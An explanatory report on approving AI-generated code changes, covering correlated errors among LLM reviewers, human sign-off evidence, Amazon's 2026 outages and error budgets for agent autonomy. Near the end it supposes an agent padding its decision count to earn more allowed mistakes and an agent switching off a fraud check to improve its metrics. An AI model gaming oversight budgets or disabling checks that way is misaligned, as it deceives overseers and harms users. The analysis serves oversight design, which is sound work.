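Separate testing matters as much as separate review. The one-second timeout passed its tests only because the simulated bank answered so quickly, and an agent working from the assumption that every bank answers within a second would write that kind of test. The passing test would give a reviewer some reason to trust the change, even though it rests on the same assumption as the code. An agent that works only from the written requirements might simulate a slow bank.

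Isolation also addresses models' bias toward their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge code and other actions. The models were more lenient when the work appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when they saw the same work in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. This suggests the reviewer should start from a fresh context, which is easy to arrange and doesn't require a different model.

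The benefit may be modest, though. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one. It scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new one on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, and the difference was not significant. The reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request, which may have affected its score.

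It is less clear whether models favour their own work even in a fresh context. In one comparison in *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Two other models, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time, so Claude seemed to favour itself by about 11 points. Much of this apparent self-preference came from a preference for documented code, which Claude tends to write, and it disappeared once the researchers removed differences of style. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on a different task, whether a model resists a correct fix to its own draft, and found little or no self-preference. Self-preference looks like a smaller problem for code review than for judging essays.

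### Shared blind spots

Two isolated agents can still miss the same fault because they learned the same things in training.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a faulty change with probability m. Let X₁ be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. The probability that both miss it is the expected value of X₁X₂. This equals the product of the two expected values, m², plus the covariance, which is the correlation ρ times the variance m(1 − m). So

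P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If the first reviewer has missed a fault, the second catches it with probability (1 − m)(1 − ρ). For m = 0.3, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both reviewers miss the fault | Second catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 53% |
| 0.39 | 17.2% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |

At ρ = 1 the second reviewer is useless, however many approvals the log shows.

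The values 0.25 and 0.39 come from recent experiments. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their written answers. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models were wrong on 28 to 36% of the questions, close to the m = 0.3 in the table, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39.

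Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges it is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so nine judges are worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and some of the questions are open to interpretation, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, which is less likely when the question is whether a change broke a payment service.

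Choosing a reviewer from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

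In the formula, with m = 0.3, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting m to 0.2 reduces them to 9.8%. Someone choosing between a more accurate reviewer and one whose misses are less correlated should therefore usually consider accuracy first.

More accurate models may also be less independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This rate of agreement isn't the ρ of the formula, but it suggests that as models improve, m will fall and ρ will rise. Two reviewers could still miss fewer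 faults overall. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.7, 7.3% of faults get past both reviewers, which is better than two independent reviewers at m = 0.3, though much worse than the 1% that would get past both if they were independent at m = 0.1.

People probably share fewer mistakes than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from earlier research on different questions.

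Unlike those experiments, Song's involved code. When the same Claude model reviewed each piece twice, in separate conversations, the two reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song, the only author, also reports that the records of the Claude reviews are transcriptions without the raw output, so the comparison needs repeating.

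The clearest evidence on code comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs without running them, and returned each program unchanged or corrected.

| Author | Faulty programs | Reviewer | Faults repaired | Working programs broken | Final pass rate |
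|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Claude | 10 | Claude | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two-thirds of its own faulty programs, so a model can fix some of its own mistakes. Claude did better on the same programs, but it was also the better programmer. On Claude's ten failures, the outside reviewer repaired no more than Claude did, and it broke 13 programs that had worked. The numbers are small, and contest problems are unlike production changes. Also, an approver that can only accept or reject changes can't break a working program, although it might block one.

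Together, the measurements show a correlation well above zero and well below one. A second model, or a second run of the same model, can catch problems the first review missed, but a company that multiplies the two miss rates as if they were independent will underestimate the chance that both miss the same problem.

### Should a machine have the final say?

The case for machine approvers rests on attention and speed. A model reads the last file of a long change as thoroughly as the first, at any hour. It can apply the same checklist to every change, and it has no colleague to please. Copilot usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub. The case is stronger when there is more code to review. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to multiply the amount of code by four to ten, and they think line-by-line human review would then lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping.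 They want engineers to review designs and policies instead.

However, a consistent reviewer can miss the same type of fault every time. Human reviewers differ, so one may catch a type of fault that another always misses. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* examines how models' approvals of faulty code cluster in particular types of bug.

That paper, published in 2026, also describes the opposite error, in which models find fault with code that meets its requirements. If one model approves every change in a company, the bugs it tends to accept will get through on every team.

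Clark and Wilson's defence against collusion, choosing the reviewer at random, doesn't help when every possible reviewer is a copy of the same model. Repeated requests are a further weakness. After Copilot's approval lapses, the author can ask for a new review, and an author whose change didn't get approval could make a trivial edit and try again. If each review independently misses a fault 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five reviews approves the faulty change is

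1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Reviews by one model are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, an impatient engineer could resubmit a rejected change until the model approves it as easily as a dishonest one could. A company can prevent this by sending a change to a person after the first refusal.

The other objection is accountability. Smith points out that Copilot can't lose its job and doesn't attend the meeting where a team works out what went wrong. A human approver has a reputation at stake, which is part of why a second signature deters fraud. GitHub says the developer who presses "Merge" is responsible. But when Copilot gives the only approval, that developer may also be the one who asked for the change. One person is then accountable for both proposing and releasing it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

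A company might reasonably accept that for documentation, or for a setting that the pipeline can restore in seconds. For the payment timeout, it would do better to use Copilot as an extra reviewer and still require a second engineer to approve.

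## What human sign-off catches and what it costs

Asking a second engineer to approve the payment timeout makes sense only if that engineer might notice a problem that the author, the tests and Copilot all missed. The approval also takes the engineer's time and delays the change. Although this control is common, there is little direct evidence of how many faults it stops. Most research compares organisations that approve changes in different ways.

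### DORA's surveys

DORA surveys software professionals about their teams' practices and results, then looks for correlations between the answers. In its 2019 report, approval by a change advisory board (CAB) or a senior manager outside the team correlated with slower delivery. DORA also tested whether more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate (the share of changes that cause a failure) and found no evidence that it was.

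The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by the programme's founders, had reported much the same. In a passage quoted in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021), it links outside approval to slower delivery, rarer deployments and slower recovery from failures, but finds no correlation with the change fail rate. It calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". That would be fair if outside approval slowed teams down and prevented nothing, but a survey can't establish the second point.

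One difficulty is the size of releases. DORA argues that slow approval leads teams to save up their edits and release them together, which makes failures more likely. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of containing a fault. A release with one edit then fails 1% of the time, and a release with 20 edits fails

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of the time. The engineers haven't made any more mistakes per edit, but after a failure they have 20 edits to search through, and a rollback removes the good ones along with the bad.

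A board could therefore catch many faults and still show no benefit in a survey. Suppose 6% of a team's releases fail without a board. With a board, the releases get larger and 10% of them contain a fault, but the board stops 40% of the faulty ones. The failure rate is still about 6%.

The correlations also don't show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA warns that organisations often respond to outages by adding approvals, so some teams may have boards because their systems were already fragile, and those systems might fail even more often without the boards. Respondents also report their own failure rates, which a developer who never gets called at night may not know well.

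DORA recommends review by a teammate, automated tests and monitoring to catch what the reviewer misses, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. The surveys are better evidence for this combination than for the effect of review itself, because teams with good peer review probably have good tests too.

### A million changes at financial firms

Records of actual changes avoid some of these problems. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, collected such records for 2019. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers over a million production changes, mainly from 23 firms. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. (The review counts 13,767 of these incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, so its rates are probably approximate.)

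Changes that firms consider high-risk or high-impact are called "major" and usually need approval from a change advisory board (CAB). The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The Financial Conduct Authority wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate.

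Major changes are more complex and harder to break into small steps, so they would probably fail more often under any form of approval. Their higher failure rate therefore isn't evidence against boards.

Firms shorten the usual checks on emergency changes to get them out quickly, yet only about 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. If full review prevented a large share of failures, the emergency rate would probably be higher. However, the FCA suggests that firms may not have logged some failures separately because an incident was already open. Engineers may also take more care during an outage, and many emergency changes are probably small, such as restoring an old setting.

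The FCA's review also offers little support for peer review. It describes peer review and manual testing as prone to human error and favours more automation. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had better results, as DORA's argument about release size would predict. But firms that did more of their development with DevOps methods, in which developers and operations staff share the work, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion about DevOps.

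### What a high approval rate means

A board can review proposals carefully and still approve more than 90% of them. If only 5% are faulty, a perfect board would approve the other 95%. Determining whether a board approves proposals without scrutiny therefore requires looking at which ones it rejects.

Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes, approves 950 and rejects 50. At the FCA's rate of 3.8%, about 36 of the approved changes cause incidents. If all 50 rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board has stopped 50 of 86, or 58%. If the board's choices were no better than random, only about two of the rejected changes would have caused incidents, and it has stopped two of 38, or 5%. The approval rate is 95% in both cases, and firms rarely learn what a rejected change would have done.

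A board that never rejects anything can still have an effect. An engineer who expects questions about the rollback plan is more likely to write one, and may drop a weak proposal rather than defend it to managers. The board can also ask for amendments before approving a proposal. A record with no rejections could therefore come from a board that deters or amends bad proposals, or from one that does nothing.

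Companies could slip proposals with known faults into the queue and count how many the board catches, much as Song did with AI reviewers. To measure deterrence as well as detection, a company could excuse a random half of its lower-risk changes from the board, tell the authors before they start work, and compare failures between the two halves.

The delay a board causes is easier to estimate. If it meets once a week, a change that becomes ready at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. In the example, the 950 approved changes wait a total of 3,325 days, or about 67 days for each rejection. That much delay may be worthwhile to stop a botched switch between data centres, but it is far too much if some of the waiting changes are security patches.

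The research firm Forrester reports a more favourable result in *The New Change Management*. Effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with good availability in its research on technology operations, but sending every change to a CAB had no correlation with availability, business results or failure rates. Forrester sees no conflict with DORA's research, which it says was about who approves changes, not whether to have a process. The correlation between effective change management and availability is hard to interpret, though. If respondents rated their own process, those whose systems rarely fail would tend to call it effective, whatever it consisted of.

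Boards may be more useful for coordination than for finding faults. The FCA suggests that many of them play a "flight control" role. For example, a board might notice that the payments team plans to change its timeout on the same night that the network team plans to move traffic to another data centre. A reviewer on either team could easily miss the clash because they would see only one of the changes. DORA recommends that boards keep this role and leave detailed review to teammates and automated checks.

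### How many changes people can review

Moving approval from a weekly board to teammates shortens the wait, but somebody still has to read the changes. Suppose a team has five engineers who can each review ten changes carefully in a day. Together they can cover 50. If the team and its agents propose 200 changes a day, then

1 − 50 ÷ 200 = 75%

of them go unread or get only a skim.

If a careful review takes 40 minutes and the team has 2,000 minutes a day for reviews (which leaves little time for anything else), the engineers can carefully review 50 of the 200 changes that arrive each day. The queue then grows by 150 changes a day. After one working week, 750 changes are waiting, which is another 15 days of work. If the engineers instead review all 200 changes each day, each change gets ten minutes. A ten-minute review looks the same as a 40-minute one in a simple log of approvals.

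To see the effect on safety, suppose ten of the 200 changes are faulty and a careful reviewer catches 60% of faults. The team lets the changes it can't review go live.

| How the team uses reviewers | Changes reviewed | Faults caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every change (needs 20 engineers) | 200 | 6.0 |
| One reviewer each for 50 random changes | 50 | 1.5 |
| Two reviewers each for 25 random changes | 25 | 1.1 |
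| One reviewer each for the 50 riskiest changes, which include eight of the faults | 50 | 4.8 |

A second reviewer makes each approval more reliable, but a team with no spare reviewers can then cover only half as many changes. If each reviewer independently misses a share m of the faults, pairs of reviewers catch (1 + m) ÷ 2 times as many faults in total as the same people working alone. Here m is 0.4, so pairs catch 70% as many. The ratio is below 1 for any m below 1, so pairing reviewers reduces the total number of faults caught whenever the team picks changes to review at random.

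Five engineers catch about three times as many faults when they review the riskiest changes as when they review changes picked at random. This works only if the team can tell in advance which changes are risky. If the 50 changes judged riskiest contain no more faults than any other 50, the engineers catch 1.5 faults, the same as with random selection.

The example may soon be common. Papapanagiotou and colleagues forecast that AI will multiply the amount of code by four to ten, which would put a team that can only just keep up today in this position or a worse one.

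### Approval where it can change the decision

People who approve almost everything may also stop paying attention, as Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* cites alarm fatigue and the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far. It reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree. These companies have long experience operating large systems, but they also sell automation. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of approvals that reviewers gave without reading the change.

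Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It warns that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent with no limits. It recommends pausing the agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome.

If an agent proposes restarting a crashed payment server, an engineer will approve almost every time, usually without any information that the monitoring software lacks. But if the agent proposes cutting the payment timeout to one second, an engineer who has dealt with slow banks might refuse or choose another number.

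Under AWS's scheme, fixed rules decide which actions need approval, based on the type of action, what it affects, and signals such as the time of day or recent anomalies. A language model may advise but doesn't make the final decision, because malicious text the agent has read could also persuade the model that the action is low-risk.

As a baseline, an agent may read data freely, needs one reviewer for a low-risk write, and needs stricter approval to delete data or move money. A person must still review every low-risk write, which could be most of the 200 changes in the example. AWS therefore lets a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as one command on one resource, so that later matching actions can go ahead, much like a standard change. AWS advises against approving a whole type of action without limits on its details, because people would then have no control over any action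 of that type.

Reviewers should see the action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. The system should also record when it notifies each reviewer and when they answer. A company can then look for hurried approvals, such as a 600-line change approved after nine seconds, which the reviewer almost certainly hasn't read.

When nobody answers an approval request in time, it goes to another person or the system falls back on a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the action. Blocking can be unsafe when the action is a repair, such as fixing a bank's system that has hung at three in the morning while payments are failing.

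### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two outages that month. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon recorded about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. According to the documents, Q, Amazon's AI assistant, was one of the causes.

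On 5 March a production change at Amazon caused an outage that lost the company 6.3 million orders. The outage lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, prices and account information, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Whoever deployed the change had not used Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving changes.

A stricter approval rule would not have stopped the 5 March change if the engineer could still have bypassed it. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, another summary of Business Insider's report, also lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. A protected branch and separate deployment credentials address that problem more directly than an extra reviewer.

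Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who knew the system well might have spotted the mistake, but one who checked the change against the same wiki would probably have approved it.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce technology, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* mentions ordering and payments among these systems.

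According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it and get it approved in an internal tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called the new measures "controlled friction" and promised longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

DORA's research gives a reason to doubt this kind of response, because extra approvals delay changes and encourage larger releases. But Amazon limited the extra work to its most important systems and to three months, and combined it with automated checks. If Amazon had enough reviewers for those systems, a second reviewer could catch some faults the first missed without taking anyone away from another critical change.

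Amazon may still have had too few reviewers. Shopifreaks (2026), also relaying Business Insider, reported in April that Amazon's retail division was tracking AI adoption in more than 2,100 engineering teams and expected at least 25 of them to increase their output tenfold during the year. If one of those teams worked on a Tier-1 system and went from one reviewer per change to two, it would need 20 times as many reviews.

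### The dispute over senior sign-off

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a mailing-list copy of the newspaper's article, attributes this rule to Treadwell's briefing note for a meeting on 10 March.

*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it did not require such sign-off. In its own statement, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

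The newspaper also said it had seen two versions of an internal document for the meeting. According to Roytburg, the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

Amazon's denial is compatible with the reset. The two-reviewer rule applied to changes to Tier-1 systems whether or not the engineer had used AI, so an engineer who used AI on one would have needed more approvals even without a rule about AI. That doesn't explain the briefing note's sentence about senior engineers. The sentence may describe a proposal that Amazon dropped, or one group's practice that the newspaper mistook for a company rule, but the public accounts don't settle it.

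Such a rule would have been hard to operate anyway. If only one of the five engineers in the earlier example were senior, that person could carefully review ten changes a day, or 5% of the 200. The rule would also depend on engineers admitting that they had used AI, and an engineer in a hurry would have a reason not to. Seniority also matters less than knowing the system. A junior engineer who handled last month's bank failure might review the timeout better than a senior engineer from another team.

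If the reset began around the time of the meeting, its 90 days ended in early June 2026. There seems to be no public account of whether Amazon then dropped the two-reviewer rule, kept it, or replaced it with the promised safeguards.

In October the company published a memo to its software engineers on a different subject, how AI is changing their job. Terkowitz (2026) introduces it in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible and calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures of their work. It favors measuring long-term results, but says these are slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends.

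The reset has the same problem. Even if outages fell during the 90 days, the second reviewer may not have been the reason, because Amazon introduced the documentation and the automated checks at the same time. Outages would also probably have fallen anyway after such an unusually bad week. Amazon could have measured the second reviewer's effect by requiring one on a random half of the 335 systems, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two halves.

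## Error budgets: halting changes after too much failure

A reviewer judges one change at a time. A company can review every change carefully and still give its users an unreliable service, because small failures add up and nobody approves the total. An *error budget* caps that total. It is the amount of failure that the reliability target leaves room for:

error budget = 1 − SLO.

An SLO of 99.9% leaves an error budget of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. The budget can also be a length of time. Four weeks contain 28 × 24 × 60 = 40,320 minutes, so a 0.1% budget allows about 40 minutes of complete outage, or about 400 minutes in which a tenth of requests fail.

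An outage can use up different shares of a budget counted in minutes of downtime and one counted in failed requests. A service that receives a million requests over four weeks averages about 25 a minute, so a 40-minute outage during average traffic loses about 1,000 of them. If lunchtime is three times as busy, an outage of the same length then loses nearly 3,000. Google usually counts requests, because its services run in so many places that some part of each is nearly always up.

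Each extra nine in the SLO cuts the error budget to a tenth, so the target determines how much room there is for change. Google gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would save 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than $900. After buying YouTube, Google set a lower target for it than for its business products, because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more.

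### Developers against reliability engineers

Roth (2015) explains in *(Un)Reliability Budgets* why Google wanted an error budget. Google judged its developers largely on how quickly they released new code and its site reliability engineers on how reliable the service was. Developers also knew more about the work that had gone into a release, while reliability engineers knew more about how the service was performing.

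So the two sides argued about how much to test, how often to release, how long to run a canary and what to do after a rollback. Some teams preferred to make a quick fix and try again, and others waited for the next scheduled release. Roth reports that both approaches delivered new features at the same rate, but the quick fixes led to many more releases and rollbacks.

Without an agreed measure, the better negotiator tends to win. Under what Roth calls an "unreliability budget", product managers set an SLO for the quarter and monitoring software measures the result. Releases continue while some of the budget remains, and once it is gone, only critical bug fixes go out. If the SLO is 99.999% and one problem causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail, it uses 20% of the budget.

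Under an error budget, a developer who skips tests risks their own next launch. Roth says developers become "self-policing", taking more risks when there is plenty of budget and asking for more tests when there is little. Google also doesn't consider it an achievement when a service greatly exceeds its SLO, since the team is probably being too cautious or paying for spare capacity.

This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch, as Google acknowledges. Loosening the SLO enlarges the budget, and Roth says a team that has trouble releasing features may choose to do so. That is reasonable if users wouldn't notice, but the product managers who set the SLO also want the launches, so someone else should have to approve loosening it.

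### Google's example policy

An error budget has no effect until a company agrees on what happens when a team overspends it. Thurgood's template is useful because it is short and covers most of the awkward cases.

While the service meets its SLO, releases go ahead as usual. If it has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts changes until the service is back within its SLO. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for "P0" (highest-priority) problems, for which everyone drops other work.

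The cause of the failure determines what the team works on while changes are halted. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget, if a postmortem reveals a way to depend less heavily on another service, or if the monitoring missed errors that would have broken the SLO. It may continue working on features if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases, or if the errors came from a load test or affected no users. It is unclear whether these exceptions also let the team release the features it writes.

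If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (here, 200 failed requests), the team must conduct a postmortem with at least one P0 action to fix the root cause, even if most of the budget is left. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must include a P0 item to fix it in the next quarter's plan. Disputes about the calculation or its consequences go to the chief technology officer.

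The P0 exemption is necessary because a halt that blocked repairs would prolong the failure. It is also the easiest clause to abuse, because teams in a hurry tend to call their changes emergencies. To check for abuse, a company could compare the number of P0 releases during each halt with the number in an ordinary month.

How long a halt lasts depends on the period over which failures are counted. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, compare calendar months with a rolling window. With calendar months, a team that exceeds its budget on the 1st is frozen for the whole month, while one that exceeds it on the 28th may be barely affected. In a rolling 30-day window, each failure drops out of the total after 30 days. A service that is 20 minutes over budget must wait until 20 minutes of old failures have dropped out. In practice it waits a little longer,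 until about 20% of its budget is available. They recommend the rolling window, but concede that a service that uses its whole budget in one day would be frozen for a month, which may not be acceptable.

### Burn rate

Waiting for the budget to run out wastes most of the information in it. A better signal is the *burn rate*, which Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines as how fast a service uses its budget relative to the SLO:

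burn rate = error rate ÷ (1 − SLO).

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. At higher rates, a full budget lasts for the period divided by the burn rate. For an SLO of 99.9% over 30 days:

| Burn rate | Error rate | A full budget lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 days | Service exactly on target |
| 10 | 1% | 3 days | One-second timeout in the 5% canary |
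| 200 | 20% | 3.6 hours | One-second timeout for everyone |
| 1,000 | 100% | 43 minutes | Complete outage |

Google recommends calling an engineer when a service has used 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. Thirty days are 720 hours, so these thresholds correspond to burn rates of

0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4 and 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6.

A service that uses 10% of its error budget in three days gets a ticket for the next working day. The one-hour alert also checks the last five minutes, so it stops soon after the problem ends.

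A delivery pipeline can respond to the same alert by pausing every rollout and reversing the most recent one. Suppose the one-second timeout goes out to everyone. The average burn rate over the past hour passes 14.4 after

14.4 ÷ 200 × 60 ≈ 4.3 minutes,

when the service has used 2% of its budget. The pipeline can stop with 98% left.

In the canary, the burn rate is only 10, so the one-hour alert never fires and the six-hour alert takes 3.6 hours to fire. Comparing the canary with the control group would reveal the fault much sooner, so the burn-rate alert is mainly a backstop for faults that get past the canary.

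Alerts are too slow for very strict targets. With an SLO of 99.999%, a complete outage uses a month's budget in 26 seconds, which is less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a measurement. If a change is released to 1% of users first, an outage affecting only those users takes 43 minutes to use the same budget.

 

In a small service, a single failed request can halt the pipeline, even though it may be insignificant. If a service gets ten requests an hour and one fails, the error rate for that hour is 10%. This is 100 times the allowed rate of 0.1%, so the burn rate is 100, and the failure uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget. Google suggests adding artificial requests or monitoring several small services together. However, artificial requests can hide a fault if they succeed while real ones fail.

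### What automation does to the sum

Suppose 2% of changes fail, close to the 1.6% that the FCA found at financial firms, and each failure costs 150 errors. A change then costs 0.02 × 150 = 3 errors on average. With a budget of 1,000 errors:

| Changes in four weeks | Expected failed changes | Expected errors | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 120 | 12% |
| 333 | 6.7 | 999 | 100% |
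| 400 | 8 | 1,200 | 120% |

A team that makes 40 changes by hand can expect to stay well within its error budget. If an agent raises the number to 400, the team should expect to exceed the budget, even though each change is no riskier than before. A reviewer who looked at any one change would have no more reason to reject it than before.

These are averages, and the team might have fewer failures. It exceeds the budget if seven or more changes fail. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 69% with 400 changes and negligible with 40. Some requests also fail when nobody changes anything, which leaves less of the budget for failed changes. If these background errors use half the budget, 167 changes are enough, on average, to use up the rest.

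To stay within the whole budget with N changes, the team needs

N × P(failure) × errors per failure ≤ 1,000.

With 400 changes, the team could cut the failure rate from 2% to below 1.7%, or use smaller canaries and faster rollbacks to cut the errors per failure from 150 to 125. The team might be better off than the table suggests if the agent is only splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since each piece is less likely to contain a fault.

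### Letting the budget set an agent's autonomy

The simplest rule is a switch, with releases on while budget remains and off when it is gone. Google notes that subtler rules work better, such as slowing releases as the budget gets low. For an agent, a company could require more sign-offs instead. An invented schedule for the payment service might be:

| Budget left | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
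| More than 50% | Deploy any change that passes the tests and the canary |
| 20% to 50% | Deploy standard changes alone, and get sign-off for the rest |
| Less than 20% | Get sign-off for every change |
| None | Make only urgent repairs and security fixes, with sign-off |

If the agent makes 400 changes in four weeks and each causes three errors, it can be expected to lose full autonomy around day 12 and to need sign-off for every change by around day 19, before the budget runs out. However, the extra reviews arrive when engineers are already busy with failures. A team that can review 50 changes a day would also have to slow down an agent that proposes 200 a day.

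Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the idea to an agent's decisions rather than to users' requests. Their budget is

B = (1 − SLO) × N,

where N is the number of decisions. An agent with a 99% target that makes 10,000 decisions may get 100 wrong. Invented facts, actions outside the agent's remit, policy breaches and cost overruns all count, as well as ordinary failures. The agent's autonomy is then a function of the remaining budget that never rises as the budget falls.

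The paper proposes such a budget but does not test an agent under one. Its three studies classify 62 public agent failures, 22 tools and 35 company deployments. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms they describe at a very large company, but they report no results for the budget.

The formula also has a weakness that the original doesn't, because an agent largely controls how many decisions it makes, while users control how many requests a service gets. If the agent adds 10,000 trivial decisions, such as checking whether a server is up, it is allowed 100 more mistakes, which could all be serious. Bad decisions are also harder to count than failed requests, because somebody has to recognise them first.

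*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes an "Agentic Autonomy Budget" that combines error-budget use with computing costs and the time people spend on review. This proposal too is conceptual, and each company would choose how much weight to give each part.

The evidence is better for a narrower task, deciding how many servers a service needs. In *BACC*, Liu, Farkiani and colleagues (2026) tested software that runs fewer servers and accepts some slow responses when much of the error budget remains, and adds spare servers when little remains. In simulations it met the SLO in all 20 settings, against 16 for the standard tool in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services. On real servers with bursty traffic, it met the SLO in all three runs, while the standard tool failed in all three.

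Software can use the remaining budget to decide how much risk to take. But a shortage of servers shows up within minutes, and adding more usually fixes it. Some changes an agent might make to a payment database could cause problems that take longer to notice or are harder to fix.

### What the budget misses

An error budget counts harm only after users have suffered it. This is acceptable for failed page loads, because the SLO deliberately allows some failure, and canaries and burn-rate alerts keep each failure small. But in a December 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers wrote that their products now have potential losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, which need "error budgets of zero". For these, a company has to act before the harm occurs, for example by deducting each action's expected harm from a risk budget in advance.

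The article describes an automated tool at Google that cut the computing quotas of services that weren't using them. In 2021 the tool received wrong figures for a critical service and scheduled a cut that would leave it with far less than it needed. The tool delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received a notice, and the cut caused a significant outage. During those weeks the pending cut caused none of the failures that an error budget counts, so a rule that grants autonomy while the budget is healthy would have let the tool go ahead.

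Some harmful changes even improve the budget. If an agent switches off a slow fraud check, more payments succeed.

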